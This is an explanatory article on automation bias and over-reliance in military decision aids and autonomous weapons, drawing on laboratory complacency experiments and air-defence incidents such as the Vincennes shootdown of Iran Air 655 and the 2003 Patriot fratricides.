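# Over-reliance on autonomous weapons and military decision aids: how soldiers come to defer to machines that have performed well

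## What over-reliance on a machine is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on a machine means following its output when one's own judgment would have been better, or not checking the output when a check would have been worth the effort. Pilots, doctors and drivers all do it. In armed forces, it can lead soldiers to kill the wrong people, because they now use software to find and rank targets, and some weapons can fire without a further command.

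Over-reliance is an awkward problem because it develops when a machine performs well. Soldiers have good reason to rely on a machine that is usually right, and most of the time they get better results with it than without it. Over-reliance is the harmful part of this otherwise sensible habit, and separating the two requires careful definitions and a little arithmetic.

### How a machine enters an attack

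Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain. The steps are finding a possible target, identifying it, choosing it over other possible targets, approving the attack, carrying out the strike and assessing the result. A machine can take part in each of them.

When a crew defends an airbase with missiles, radar first finds an object in the air. Software compares its speed, height and radio signals with stored profiles and labels it friendly, hostile or unknown. The same software ranks hostile objects by how soon they will arrive. An officer approves a shot, and a computer works out when to launch. The missile steers itself through the last seconds of flight, and the radar then shows whether the object has gone. In a planned strike on a building, the steps take days instead of seconds, but software can still pick a vehicle out of drone footage, suggest who owns it, place it on a list,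 estimate how many civilians are nearby and compare images from before and after the strike.

Even when a person must approve an attack, that decision depends on all the earlier steps. If software has mislabelled an airliner as a bomber, the officer receives a hostile track with a priority number and may not see how uncertain the identification was. Militaries are also giving software more of this early work. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), citing documents seen by Bloomberg, reports that the US Department of Defense approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets.

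### Decision aids, supervised weapons and autonomous weapons

A decision aid identifies, ranks or recommends, and a person accepts or rejects the result. A supervised weapon engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person.

Another common set of terms describes the person's role in an attack. A person is "in the loop" if no attack happens until they act, "on the loop" if the weapon attacks unless they stop it, and "out of the loop" if the weapon needs nobody after activation. An operator's inattention therefore holds up an attack if they are in the loop but lets it go ahead if they are on the loop.

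The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the official American categories, which the Department of Defense set out in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). The match is imperfect, since the Department counts supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon. Its category for a person in the loop is the "semi-autonomous" weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected. This includes homing missiles, and also weapons whose software finds, identifies and prioritises possible targets, as long as the operator still chooses which to engage. A stand-alone program that drafts target lists may affect who is killed as much as any missile does, but it appears to fall outside the directive because the Department exempts systems that are not weapons.

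The same hardware can also belong to more than one category. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts that person in the loop. The category here depends on the army's rules, which the army can change quickly.

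Governments have not agreed on definitions. In November 2026 a UN arms conference fell short of a mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons because the United States and Russia opposed it (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The American wording may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that he was concerned about a rapid update, and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force.

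These distinctions determine what researchers can learn about over-reliance. They can observe how the user of a decision aid or the supervisor of a weapon responds when the machine is wrong. With a fully autonomous weapon, there is no operator to observe during the engagement. The person relying on it is the commander who decided to switch it on, perhaps hours earlier and with little idea of what it would encounter.

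### The ways of relying badly

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. Complacency is checking a machine less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. The two overlap a good deal, but automation bias is roughly about how a person weighs advice, and complacency is about how closely a person watches the machine.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, defines automation bias more broadly, as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Many writers do the same, but this definition doesn't separate the bias from the over-reliance it can cause. Operators may over-rely on a machine without being biased, because they have forty tracks on the screen and no time to look at any of them, or because their orders are to follow the machine.

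Over-reliance leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice. The British Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence against the software, and 736 people who ran its branches were wrongly prosecuted as a result. Kahn and colleagues' military example is the Patriot air defence missile, whose crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. In 2016 a Tesla driver who was watching a film died after the car's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. An air defence crew would make the same kind of error if it missed a low-flying drone because the drone never appeared on the display and nobody looked out of the window.

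People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, or more often than its record warrants. Calibrated trust lies between the two and matches how reliable the machine is in the current conditions. Software that labels aircraft accurately over open sea may do badly near a busy civilian airport, and if it does, an operator who trusts it as much there as she did at sea is no longer calibrated.

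Advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow it or reject it, which gives four outcomes:

| | Operator follows | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance (algorithm aversion, if it is a habit) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Commission error. It is over-reliance if the operator's own judgment, or a worthwhile check, would have been right | Correct rejection: the operator catches the machine's error |

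Omission errors fit the bottom left cell if one treats the machine's silence as advice that nothing is there.

### A thousand radar contacts

Suppose an operator must label 1,000 radar contacts as hostile or not hostile, with a decision aid that also labels each one. The aid mislabels 50 contacts, and the operator working alone would mislabel 100. Both would be wrong on 20 contacts, only the aid on 30, only the operator on 80, and neither on the remaining 870.

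An operator who follows the machine every time judges 950 contacts correctly, compared with 900 unaided. But she gets 30 contacts wrong that she would have judged correctly by herself. Her commander, comparing the figures from before and after the machine arrived, sees 50 fewer mistakes. The commander can't tell from the total that she could have got another 30 right, because nobody recorded what she would have decided without the machine. The total also doesn't show whether those 30 were all stray weather balloons or included an airliner.

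Whether she has over-relied on the machine depends on what information was available to her. She and the machine would disagree on 110 contacts, and the machine is right on 80 of those, or 73%. If she knows only that, she should side with the machine every time, and doing so is a sound policy even though it leads to 30 errors. She has over-relied if she could have checked something that distinguishes the 30 from the 80. For example, if a glance at the altitude readout would show that a supposed attacker is climbing like an airliner on a normal departure, a better policy was available, and her failure to look is over-reliance.

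At ten seconds per contact, checking every contact would take nearly three hours of attention and save at most 30 contacts. That time would be well worth spending to save an airliner, but not to save balloons.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this reasoning into a formal definition. They look only at cases where person and machine disagree, and define the reliance level as the probability that the person then goes with the machine:

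γ = Pr(final decision = machine's advice | machine's advice ≠ person's own judgment)

Over-reliance is a γ higher than that of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information. The baseline is the score of the person alone or the machine alone, whichever is higher, here 950. The benchmark is the best score anyone could reach by choosing between the two judgments case by case. In the example, the benchmark is 980 if the available information perfectly identifies the machine's errors, and 950 if it does not help at all.

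The definition also distinguishes an operator who follows the machine too often from one who follows it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. The table compares five ways of handling the same 1,000 contacts, assuming the information would allow perfect sorting.

| How the operator decides | Labels right | Wrong advice followed (of 30) | Right advice rejected (of 80) | Sides with the machine when they disagree |
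|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the machine | 900 | 0 | 80 | 0% |
| Always follows it | 950 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Overrides it with some skill | 950 | 10 | 20 | 64% |
| Overrides it at random | about 936 | about 22 | about 22 | 73% |
| Overrides it only when it is wrong | 980 | 0 | 0 | 73% |

The operator who always follows the machine and the one who overrides it with some skill are equally accurate, though only the second is still judging its advice. The random overrider scores higher than she would unaided but lower than the machine. Human-machine teams have done worse than the machine alone in many experiments, and Guo and colleagues point out that researchers then reach contradictory verdicts. Some take the shortfall as a sign that people rely on the machine too little, while others take the number of accepted errors as a sign that they rely on it too much. Neither is true of the random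 overrider, who sides with the machine exactly as often as the ideal operator does. Her whole loss comes from failing to tell its good advice from its bad.

### What researchers measure

Most experiments borrow a design from the study of human advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the judge-advisor framework. The participant makes a first judgment, sees the machine's advice and then makes a final decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that 20 used this kind of sequence. The first judgment lets researchers detect over-reliance because it stands in for what the person would have done alone.

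Decision accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies, but the radar example shows why it is not enough. The switching rate is a closer measure of over-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines it as the share of disagreements in which people abandon their own answer for the machine's. The rate alone does not show whether switching was wise, since the random and the ideal operator in the table both switch 73% of the time.

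Researchers therefore also count errors when the advice is wrong, and how much over-reliance they find depends heavily on how they define it. If over-reliance means agreeing with any wrong advice, the operator who always follows the machine over-relies 50 times. If it means giving up a correct judgment for a wrong one, as in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), she over-relies 30 times. The other 20 times she would have been wrong anyway, so we can't tell from her agreement whether she relied on the machine. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) mentions a third definition, using a machine that is less reliable than oneself, and by that definition she never over-relies. The figure of 30 is closest to the ordinary idea that she would have done better alone, although it leaves out any of the 20 shared errors that a worthwhile check would have caught.

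Counting errors has a practical drawback too. A good machine is seldom wrong, so an experimenter who wants enough wrong advice to count must run a very long experiment or use a worse machine. The AI assistants in *Adjust for Trust* were right 71% and 64% of the time. People may well treat a machine that fails one time in three differently from one that fails one time in twenty, and the second is the one that a soldier is likely to stop checking. (How trust builds up over a long run of good results is a subject with its own experiments.)

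Experimenters can also measure the checking itself by timing the interval between advice and decision, or by logging which screens and raw data the participant opens before deciding. These measures can reveal complacency before the machine makes an error. But an expert may decide quickly because the case is easy, an interruption may slow a decision, and a participant may open a screen without reading it. Neither measure shows how much checking would have been enough, which depends on the machine's error rate and on how serious a mistake would be.

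Trust questionnaires are the easiest measure to collect and probably the least informative, because they measure an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it.

Their review also suggests why laboratory figures may not apply to soldiers. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly lay people or online workers, and seven simulated the AI instead of building one. The design may also understate over-reliance. Asking for a first judgment makes participants think before they see the advice, whereas an air defence operator usually sees the machine's label as soon as the contact appears. She may never form a view of her own, in which case the 110 disagreements would not occur and she would have no initial judgment to abandon.

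Most of these measures are unavailable in combat. A crew seldom records its own judgment before the machine labels a contact, and it may never learn what the contact was. Investigators have to rely on accident inquiries and operators' recollections, and sometimes on a figure for how long each approval took.

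## 1983 to 1999: experiments show that reliable machines are checked less

Combat produces few of these measurements, so most of what researchers know about over-reliance comes from laboratories. Many of the early experiments simulated cockpits. Aviation was automating quickly at the time, largely because investigators had blamed many air accidents on human error, and it seemed that giving people's tasks to computers would remove their mistakes. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes how the industry and its regulators pushed for more automation for this reason, while nuclear power and medicine were also automating.

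The reasoning was partly right, since the automated aids were generally accurate and aircraft flew safely with them. But people stayed in the cockpit and the control room, and designers had often given little thought to the work those people still had to do.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote *Ironies of Automation* (1983) mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process while operators watch it and take over if something goes wrong. She starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the rare and difficult ones, and they are also given the new job of monitoring the machine.

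Taking over becomes harder with time, because skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has only been watching may have become a novice again. That person will also have to take over when something is already wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing what happens.

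Operators who have only been watching also lack a current picture of the plant. When operators controlled the process by hand, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds has no time for that.

Bainbridge reported a worry that these problems would get worse with time, because former manual operators were supervising the first automated plants and relying on skills that their successors would never acquire. Some operators apparently preferred to stay in practice. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

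Short spells of automation don't seem to do this kind of damage. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 18 young adults perform three simulated flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, and then by hand again. After four rounds, they found no significant loss in performance when people returned to manual control. They left open what longer spells would do, and Bainbridge was concerned with people who rarely controlled the process.

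Bainbridge thought people could not monitor automatic systems well. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. She wrote that operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to log the readings does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

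Even attentive operators may be unable to tell whether the machine is right. A computer can weigh more variables than they can, faster and by more exact criteria, so they cannot redo its calculation in the time available and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is hard to see why operators should trust that judgment to overrule it.

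Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. She drew on earlier studies of industrial plants and pilots but ran no experiment, and she did not measure how much less people watch a machine that works well or how soon they stop watching.

### Steady and varying reliability

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* and described the results as the first empirical evidence of the effect. The Navy report had already given a detailed procedure for what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 participants aged 19 to 43.

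Each participant sat at a computer and did two jobs by hand, keeping a symbol centred with a joystick and moving fuel between tanks, while a program monitored four temperature and pressure meters. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer drifted off the centre of its meter. Usually the program detected the fault, lit a red warning light and corrected it within four seconds. When the program failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. A supervised weapon also acts by itself with a person as backup, but that person has to stop the machine rather than act when it fails to.

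Everyone worked through twelve ten-minute blocks over four sessions. The program's reliability stayed constant for one group. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in each block (87.5%) for half of that group and nine (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group, its reliability alternated between those two levels from block to block. The researchers switched the program off for the last two blocks to simulate a total failure.

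The groups did not differ significantly in the share of program failures they caught in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. The group with varying reliability was catching more than 80% after the fourth block, while detection in the constant group stayed low. According to the 1993 paper, the constant group became substantially worse at about 20 minutes. Both groups had detected faults at similarly high rates when monitoring by hand, so the constant group's low detection was not due to a lack of ability. After the program shut down, the constant group improved but still caught a smaller share than the other group.

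The difference between 87.5% and 56.25% reliability had no significant effect on how well people in the constant group monitored the program, which surprised the researchers. So the experiment shows that people check a machine less when its performance is steady, but not that they check it less the more accurate it is. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that complacency could also limit performance with systems that are 99% reliable or better, but they had not tested any.

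In the second part of the 1993 study, participants had only the meters to watch. They caught the program's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. People could evidently monitor the machine, but monitored it less well when other work competed for their attention.

### Why steady accuracy leads to misses

Parasuraman and colleagues explained the result with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and each later encounter that goes the same way reinforces that view. Routine, repetition and very high or low workload all make people more likely to rely on that first view. When a program's reliability keeps changing, its users never form a settled view of it, so they keep checking it.

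High accuracy should add to the problem, because it makes checking less rewarding. In the flight task, a fault the program missed stayed visible for ten seconds, so a participant had to look at the meters at least every ten seconds to be sure of catching them all. In a ten-minute block, a participant who glanced 60 times would find seven failures with the worse program but only two with the better one, while also having to attend to the joystick the whole time. Someone who glanced only every 25 seconds would still catch about 40% of the failures and might never learn of the rest, because the faults corrected themselves.

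A lower detection rate doesn't necessarily mean more uncorrected faults. Suppose one operator catches 40% of the better program's two failures per block, and another catches 80% of the worse program's seven. About 1.2 faults per block get past the first operator and 1.4 past the second. The better program still leaves fewer faults uncorrected, but most of its failures get through because the operator is looking elsewhere.

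### With and without a decision aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people with and without a decision aid, counting both omission and commission errors. Skitka's NASA report gives detailed figures for what is evidently the same experiment.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted on another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments, which were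 on the same screen, were always accurate.

On the six events where the aid gave no alert, students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
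|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events where the aid was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events where the aid was wrong | 2.08 | about 6 (no instruction to follow) |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid did better, which was clearly true on the twelve events where the aid failed. Over the whole session, however, the aided students gave about five more correct responses, because they gained about eleven from the aid and lost about six. The thousand radar contacts followed the same pattern, but in the 1999 study a comparison with the unaided group revealed the losses.

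The aided students gave 88.67 correct responses, almost exactly as many as the aid would have given alone. But they did not always follow the aid: they responded correctly in between five and six of the twelve cases where it failed, and failed to respond correctly to about five of its correct prompts.

The students underrated the aid. It announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were right, but they estimated both figures at about 82% on average. They still followed it when perfect instruments contradicted it. Other attitudes did correlate with errors. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate, or relieved them of responsibility, made more errors of both kinds.

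### Students, simulators and Moray's objection

Students working for course credit are a poor stand-in for soldiers, because their mistakes endanger no one and they have no professional habit of distrusting a single instrument. Pilots do have that habit, but it did not protect them in a test that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes. Before simulated flights, researchers reminded pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the cockpit display then gave a false fire warning, virtually all of them shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

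That answers the complaint about students better than the one about stakes, since the pilots also knew they were in a simulator. Real danger might make people check more carefully, or it might leave them less time to check. Participants also spent only an hour or two with machines that failed often, while soldiers may spend months with one that seldom fails. Soldiers could reasonably be expected to check less in that case, but these studies did not measure it.

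The psychologist Neville Moray raised a more basic objection. A person with several things to watch can look at only one of them at a time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. Moray argued that researchers must first establish how often an operator ought to look, given the machine's failure rate and the cost of a miss, and then show that the operator looked less often than that. For a very reliable machine, the right amount of checking may be very little. (Working out the right amount is a cost-benefit problem that researchers took up in later studies.)

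The flight task is open to this objection. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the program would handle the meters, but also to supervise the program. A participant who seldom looked at the meters could claim to be following instructions.

But optimal checking does not explain the results very well. Participants whose program always failed seven times per block had more reason to check than those whose program alternated between two failures and seven, but they caught a smaller share of the failures. The participants who caught more did not do significantly worse at tracking or fuel management, so their extra checking did not obviously interfere with their other tasks. Similarly, Skitka's aided students were no better at following the target than the unaided ones, so it is not clear what they gained by neglecting the gauges.

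In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the standard that Moray had asked for. They modelled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then applied the model to data from earlier research. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the model's optimum, which is consistent with complacency. However, they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The model's best checking pattern was also the same at every level of reliability, which casts some doubt on the idea that more reliable machines should be checked less. The evidence that people miss more failures when automation's reliability is constant is therefore stronger than the evidence for why they do.

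Alberdi and colleagues (2009) make a related complaint about the word "over-reliance". They studied alerting systems in health care and concluded that people can miss what a computer has missed for several different reasons. In their view, the word can mislead employers about these causes, and employers may then choose training or new procedures that address only some of them.

### How far the result held up

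By the 2010s, most specialists thought that automation bias occurs only when people are doing several things at once. The second experiment of 1993 had suggested this, since participants who only had to watch meters monitored them well. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, tested this view against research published from 1983 to 2015. They found 890 papers and kept 40, six of them from health care.

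The bias also appeared when people had only one task. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the machine's answers were hard to check, a difficulty Lyell and Coiera call verification complexity. A person can see at a glance that a pointer has left the middle of a meter, but checking a diagnosis may take as much work as making one. Deciding whether software has correctly identified a man in drone footage is more like checking a diagnosis, so a soldier with only that job could still be prone to over-reliance.

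The review cannot show how often people use an imperfect machine without being misled, because it included only studies in which automation had resulted in errors. Few of the 40 studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition, a comparison that was the strength of the 1999 experiment.

Lyell and Coiera think the bias depends on how much mental effort a task takes. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that participants made both omission and commission errors, and that neither more complex tasks nor interruptions made any difference. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. An earlier review of 74 studies, which the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2026) summarises, found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

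Research on current AI systems has confirmed some of the older findings and identified more influences on automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies from 2015 to 2025 with 19,774 participants. They found that the bias also varies with professional expertise, knowledge of AI and how much work it takes to verify the advice. But they treat automation bias and complacency as the same thing, so their conclusions do not separate the two.

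Doctors using language models appear susceptible too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised controlled trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning when a state-of-the-art model gave them wrong advice.

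## 1988 to 2003: air defence crews, the Vincennes and the Patriot shootings

By the time psychologists ran most of these experiments, computers were already helping soldiers decide whom to kill. Air defence crews were among the first to use computers this way, because they have very little time. An airliner covers about six nautical miles a minute, so a ship whose radar detects one 47 miles away has less than eight minutes to work out what it is, and a crew facing a ballistic missile has much less.

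Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, was in service only briefly in the 1970s. Once an officer had given permission to engage, the computer ran most of the battle without human input. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) considers this reasonable for a system meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who had worked on the US Army's air defence systems for more than 35 years. An engineer at the company that built the Patriot missile system told him that its automatic mode used engagement logic adapted from Safeguard's. But Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly planes and airliners also fly and a computer has many more chances to misidentify something.

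The Navy's Aegis system used radars, computers and displays to track many objects at once and help a ship's crew aim weapons at them. It could automate much of an engagement, from tracking to firing. But in its best-known case, people had to authorise the shot, so Aegis was closer to a decision aid than to a supervised weapon.

### Iran Air 655

On the morning of July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 06:47 GMT an Iran Air Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and the Iranian air force. Seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

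Aegis had recorded its sensor data and the buttons that operators pressed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared these recordings with the crew's testimony and found that they conflicted on almost every important point.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed |
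|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | 6760 throughout, in a mode that both civil and military aircraft use | 1100, in a military mode that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Altitude at launch | 12,950 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, about three miles from the centre | Off the usual line and moving into an attack position |

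The false identification came from a device for reading aircraft transponders, which answer a radio challenge with a code. The operator had to set the distance at which the device listened, and he apparently left it set on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground had probably answered. The operator saw the F-14 code once and announced an F-14, but Aegis's record never linked that code to the airliner.

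About a minute later an officer jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the report. He had told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, but when it reached that distance he waited, because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided whether to fire, the sailor who coordinated information about air contacts reported that the aircraft was losing height, although his own screen would have shown it climbing.

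### Did the crew trust the machine or ignore it?

Some people cite the Vincennes as a case of misplaced trust in a computer. Navy leaders had worried for weeks that the ship's Aegis system would be blamed, according to Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*. Others, including Kahn and colleagues, cite the case as an example of harm from a bias against automation.

The investigation offers some support for the first view. The F-14 label came from a machine's reading, and nobody established which aircraft had produced that reading. Once an operator entered the label in the system, it became what General George Crist, head of US Central Command, called a "positive, authoritative identification". The commander who approved the shot was on another ship and had no live data link to check the report, but he gave his approval partly because he had confidence in Aegis.

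The evidence is stronger that the crew neglected correct data. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis for tactical information. The officer advising Rogers on air threats did not look at the altitude on his console before passing on reports that the aircraft was descending. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

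Still, "rejection" is a poor description, since it implies that the crew considered the machine's output and overruled it. Rogers did not usually read the detailed data on his own console, because he thought his operators were better trained to do so. He was also watching the gunboats, and the large screens in front of him could not show altitude in real time. The crew relied on what their colleagues told them instead of the data. This resembles complacency, except that the source they failed to check was human. It is neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion.

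Senior officers disagreed about how much a check would have helped. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude would have settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. He also pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. A crew that believed every number on its screens would still have had to judge whether the contact was hostile.

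The captain of another American warship, USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reached a different judgment. He saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and decided that it was no threat to his ship. His decision was easier, since the airliner was not heading for the Sides and he was not in a gunfight.

### Why the crew thought the airliner was descending

Three other members of the Vincennes's crew supported the coordinator's report of a descent, though perhaps not independently. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who were sure they faced an F-14 unconsciously altered the data to fit. Fogarty's team also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator had read out the decreasing distance to the aircraft and others had mistaken it for altitude.

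In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding looks instead at how the Navy bought and designed Aegis. He interviewed Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had worked on the system in the 1970s. Jaffe had wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he argued about it with his boss until he was screaming. Without that indicator, operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on scratch pads. Jaffe also recalled that the developers sent the Navy a written specification and then got one meeting of a few hours to discuss it.

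Ding describes another possible source of error. Aegis first gave the airliner track number 4474, then replaced it with 4131, the number the Sides was using. Soon afterwards 4474 belonged to a US Navy aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, so an operator who asked for 4474 would have received data on the wrong plane.

The official investigation ruled out a confusion of tracks over the data link between ships. Yet its timeline shows that an operator on the Vincennes called up track number 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, when that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the crew later reported for the airliner. The match could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, at least some of the crew believed what Aegis displayed and were looking at the wrong aircraft.

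Some of Ding's evidence was gathered before the shooting. Congress's auditors published a critical report on Aegis testing three weeks after it, but they had finished their interviews in March. They found that crews in tests could guess the direction, timing and type of the coming threats. The Vincennes's crew, in combat for the first time, had to identify one ambiguous aircraft while their ship turned hard at 30 knots and fired its guns.

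The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's mistakes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had said the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor. After the investigation, Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the transponder reader follow the selected aircraft automatically. Both changes would make the right information easier to find, which would help crews that trust their machines too much or too little.

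### Patriot's reputation after 1991

Patriot gave its crews a more direct way to hand over the decision to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, so it works as a decision aid. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised weapon. Hawley says there is little between the two modes, and that a crew has few points at which to influence an engagement once it has chosen automatic.

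When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Early studies, some of them Hawley's, had suggested that the software was too "brittle" against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, which people were supposed to deal with instead.

The Gulf War of 1991 changed the Army's attitude. Semi-automatic mode gave crews too little help to engage Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles in time, so they switched to automatic. Hawley writes that the Army came out of the war "very full of itself" about Patriot, and that its pride led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. There had been reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but they were anecdotal and no one had been shot down.

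It is doubtful that Patriot had earned this trust. Hawley avoids judging how well it performed, but his references include Theodore Postol's testimony to a House committee in April 1992 that optical evidence indicated high miss rates. There is no dispute that Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. According to Ding, Army investigators blamed a software timing error, which made the system lose precision when the computer ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they doubted that crews would leave the computer running for so long.

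So the Army's confidence grew out of what it believed about Patriot's record, and the actual record may have been considerably worse. Soldiers can check a machine less because it seems to have performed well, even if nobody has confirmed that it did. That is a particular danger in air defence, where crews rarely fight and can't always tell what their missiles have hit.

The Army then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. In 1992, Hawley had been reading research on automation for another project, and he wrote a paper warning about using Patriot in automatic mode. He says his conversations with the people who developed the system and its training were unproductive. When he showed the paper to Army investigators 12 years later, one of their technical specialists told him he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

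### Three incidents in 2003

On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery detected a British Tornado. The battery's software classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed crews to fire at these in self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, which Ding quotes, found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The inquiry's wording suggests that a person made the decision. Hawley does not say which mode the battery was in, although he says units stayed in automatic mode afterwards.

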